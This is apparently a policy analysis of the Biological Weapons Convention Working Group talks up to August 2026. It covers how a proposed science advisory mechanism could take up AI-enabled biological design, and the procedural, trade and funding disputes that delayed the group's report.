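IBBIS and CEPI promised "concrete approaches" to AI threats, but their event description contains none, so it gave governments little to adopt. Their main argument resembles a paragraph in the October 2025 draft on how stronger health systems would help against both natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks, but public health officials have made that argument for decades. The draft's section on assistance after an attack doesn't mention AI or a 100-day target, and there is no sign that the event influenced it.

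UNODA lists 12 events for August 2026, and three of them name AI, so the share rose from 10% to 25%. With so few events, the rise could be chance. If the five AI events were placed at random among all 32, August would get at least three of them about a quarter of the time.

Counting only the descriptions that mention AI also misses some events. UNODA's description of a UNIDIR session on 21 August does not mention AI, but RAND's index of AI-enabled biological tools was on the programme. So at least four of the 12 events dealt with AI.

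The growth was not steady either. NTI had held events on AI in December 2023 and August 2025. At least four events took place between 10 and 15 December 2025: three early-morning sessions on consecutive days, including INHR's launch, and the American event on verification. That is more than UNODA's descriptions show for the whole August 2026 session, though the December events were spread over two official meetings. AI was probably already a regular subject by the end of 2025.

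Neither of the nonprofit events on AI had a government as co-organiser, and neither event's description identified a treaty process that should cover AI. By contrast, Panama and Peru co-organised an August 2026 event with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on mirror biology, the study of building blocks, and possibly living organisms, that are mirror images of those in nature. The organisers suggested that States parties follow the subject through the future science mechanism and the yearly declarations.

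### How the science mechanism could take up AI

The proposed science and technology advisory mechanism would be the most useful of those places. It has three parts:

- A Review Group, open to all States parties, would discuss scientific developments. It would report to States parties every year and give each Review Conference a compilation covering five years.
- A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would be the smaller body. Governments would nominate candidates and the Review Conference would appoint the members. The States parties' compulsory contributions would pay for them.
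- Temporary working groups would study particular topics for a limited time, with a mix of compulsory and voluntary funding.

Delegates provisionally agreed on the committee's size and funding in February 2026, according to CBW Events, and on the annual reports in August. The arrangement is the same kind of hybrid the trial panel tested.

Under the draft discussed in February, the Review Conference would choose "broad themes" for the mechanism. AI would fit under a theme such as new ways of designing biological parts, even if no government insisted on naming it. A temporary working group, like the one on protein design that the trial panel suggested, could also cover AI.

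How soon a temporary group could start depends on who may create it. In February some governments wanted only the Review Conference to have that power, while others wanted the annual Meeting of States Parties to have it too. Under a silence procedure in the draft, the mechanism's chair could also write to all States parties to propose a group, which would go ahead unless somebody objected. Delegates agreed that members should get 60 days' notice of a new group, or less if they consent.

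Suppose a laboratory announces in March 2028 that its new AI model has designed a working toxin unlike any known one. The mechanism's chair proposes a temporary group of experts and gives governments 30 days to object. No government objects, and the experts meet in June after 60 days' notice. If only a Review Conference could create the group, they would have to wait until 2032, when the model would be long out of date. However, a single government could have blocked the group by objecting within the 30 days.

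Similar questions arise over what the experts may write. Some delegations wanted consensus reports. If 24 members of the committee thought AI could design a dangerous virus and one did not, governments might learn nothing from a report that needed everyone's consent to each conclusion, but they would learn that the experts were nearly unanimous if the report could record disagreement. Many of the delegations that wanted consensus said they would accept a report that set out the differing views, which would solve most of the problem.

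The mechanism's survival could also depend on a small drafting choice. In February delegates disagreed about whether it should continue until a Review Conference ends it or stop unless a Review Conference renews it. Where decisions need consensus, one government could block the mechanism's termination under the first rule or its renewal under the second. According to a United Nations machine transcript, which is not an official record, Meyer read out draft wording in August under which the Review Conference would "decide on the renewal of its mandate". This wording is closer to the second rule, under which the mechanism would be easier to end.

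Appointing the first committee is also awkward, because the mechanism's chair is supposed to compile a list of members for the Review Conference to approve, but the mechanism will not have a chair until a Review Conference has created it. Guthrie thought there was a strong case for a one-off arrangement for the first committee.

Even with a mechanism, advice on AI is some way off. Nakamitsu warned in December 2025 that if the group failed to agree then, the recommendations would be delayed until 2028 at the earliest, and it did not agree. In the October 2025 draft, Meyer proposed raising the ISU from four people to only seven, to serve this mechanism, a second one for international cooperation, and several databases. Delegates later agreed to the paragraph on staffing but left the numbers blank.

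Diplomats change postings, so delegations lose people who have learned about scientific advice. Before the 2022 Review Conference, a number of people and organisations worked hard to teach delegates how such advice reaches governments. Guthrie estimated that by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of national delegates had received that teaching. Nonprofits that brief delegates on AI face the same turnover and would have to repeat their briefings every few years.

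### What was still open after August 2026

The ISU colours the draft text green where delegates have agreed it in a formal meeting and yellow where they have agreed it informally. Uncoloured text is still open, and square brackets mark proposals that some delegations do not accept. About half of the draft was green when the December 2025 session closed. Green and yellow together made up 75% by the end of the February session and 93.5% by the end of the August session.

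The remaining 6.5% would fill about two pages of a 33-page report, the length of the December version. But its length is a poor guide to how hard it is to settle. Meyer had to set aside the two words "by consensus" for the whole August session.

According to CBW Events and a transcript of the closing meeting on the United Nations website, these were the main points still open:

- whether the new bodies must decide everything by consensus;
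- what the annual Meeting of States Parties may decide between Review Conferences;
- how to word the passages on trade restrictions and on obstacles to scientific cooperation;
- who may give money to the cooperation fund, and what say donors get in how it is spent;
- how to ensure balance between regions, and between men and women, among the scientific experts;
- parts of the mandate for future talks on verification.

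None of these is about AI, though the fifth could affect the advice governments get on it. The United States wanted no reference to geography or gender. Panama replied that some regions might otherwise go unrepresented, and Uganda's delegate said his country had too many outbreaks to be left out of the discussion. A few countries build most of the leading AI models, so a committee chosen without regard to region could easily consist mainly of people from those countries. They might know the models well but have little idea how a poorly equipped laboratory would use or misuse them.

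The agreed text is less secure than it looks from the percentage, because the green paragraphs are agreed only *ad referendum* and lapse if the report as a whole fails. This protects governments that trade one point for another. For example, a country might accept weak wording on verification because it expects a generous cooperation fund, and will want to withdraw that concession if the fund is dropped.

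Yellow text is even weaker. When the August session opened, Meyer expected to turn the yellow paragraphs green quickly, but a delegation objected to the very first one. He asked why governments could not agree in the hall to wording they had accepted in small meetings. He said he was "really disappointed" and sent everyone home early that day.

On the last afternoon, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who had presided over the 2022 Review Conference, gave his farewell speech. He was optimistic, but warned delegates that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He thought governments would then be back where they were in 2021, because they would not repeat the effort.

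### What held up the report

The group had already lost a year's work in December 2024, when Russia objected to the draft late in a two-week session. According to an article reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the talks broke down on the final evening, and a single State party was to blame for undoing the progress of 2024. The timetable had given three days to compliance and verification and one to the science mechanism, so an agreement on science depended on much harder subjects.

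Disputes over procedure have also hampered the annual Meeting of States Parties. The Ninth Review Conference gave it three days a year from 2023 to 2026, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). But the meeting has to adopt rules of procedure before it can discuss substantive issues, and Russia has objected each year to how observers may take part. Without rules, delegates can do little except set the next year's dates. In December 2025 the chair suspended the meeting to look for a solution, and the planned 20-minute break lasted 90 minutes. About a dozen delegations then spoke, none of them explicitly in support of Russia, according to CBW Events.

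Losing the annual general debate is serious for anyone who wants governments to discuss AI, because a minister or ambassador can raise a subject there without proposing a text. The Working Group is no substitute because it limits general statements.

Iran slowed the December 2025 session by repeatedly proposing amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier meetings. The group had reached only page 21 of a 29-page draft when the session ended. A week before the August 2026 session, Iranian and Russian ministers met and promised to cooperate more closely in international forums, including the BWC.

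Other governments share the blame with those two. In August the United States was the only country to refuse a compromise on geography and gender, and, among the delegations that spoke, the only one to oppose funding from outside the treaty's membership. It also proposed deleting the sentence on the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines. China had already accepted "acknowledge" in place of "endorse" and would not concede more.

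In 2001 the consensus rule allowed the United States to halt the talks on a verification protocol, although a number of other countries wanted to continue. Guthrie wondered how many of the delegates now insisting on consensus knew what their predecessors had said about it then. Every side should be cautious in the argument over consensus, because the rule protects whichever government is in the minority, and that changes from decade to decade.

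Trade is probably the hardest subject. Under Article X of the treaty, member countries promise the fullest possible exchange of biological materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Countries that import technology want to be able to challenge a refused export licence, while exporting countries want to decide for themselves whether a sale might help somebody make a weapon.

A United Nations transcript of the morning meeting on 21 August records an argument about whether national rules on transfers should be consistent with the Convention, or with the Convention "including inter alia Article 10". The United States, France, Germany and Japan opposed the addition because it would single out one article. Iran, Cuba and Belarus wanted it because that section of the report was about Article X. Delegates could not settle the wording before lunch, although the difference in legal meaning is slight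 because the Convention includes all its articles.

The dispute over money concerns the proposed fund for cooperation projects. The United States objected to donors that are not States parties, a position that would exclude the European Union. The Netherlands answered that if the EU were excluded, it would be unlikely to contribute either. India pointed out that the original plan was to finance the fund through compulsory contributions, and that supporters had accepted voluntary ones to get an agreement.

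Nonprofits have a small stake in this dispute. Under the October 2025 draft, a foundation, nonprofit or company that gave at least 20% of the fund's target could attend its steering group's meetings, speak there and submit papers. A briefing or panel gives an organisation far less standing. But the fund would pay for scientific cooperation, and donors would not need to know any biology to qualify. In August delegates were discussing whether donors should be able to speak at the meetings or only submit papers.

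Some delegates have privately begun to ask whether another forum would work better. Guthrie suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, as the obvious choice. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so governments could use it to arrange scientific advice for investigations of alleged attacks without also having to agree on trade. That advice might cover AI's role in an attack that had already happened, but it would be a poor substitute for a body that could warn governments about new AI tools before an attack.

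The BWC Working Group is now at its last planned deadline. Under the schedule it adopted in March 2023, it would finish by the end of 2025 if every government agreed to do so, and otherwise in 2026. The facilitators of the small negotiating groups planned to keep consulting through the autumn. The tenth session opens on 7 December 2026. If delegates have not adopted a report by 11 December, the group's mandate will expire and the green text on the science mechanism will bind no one.
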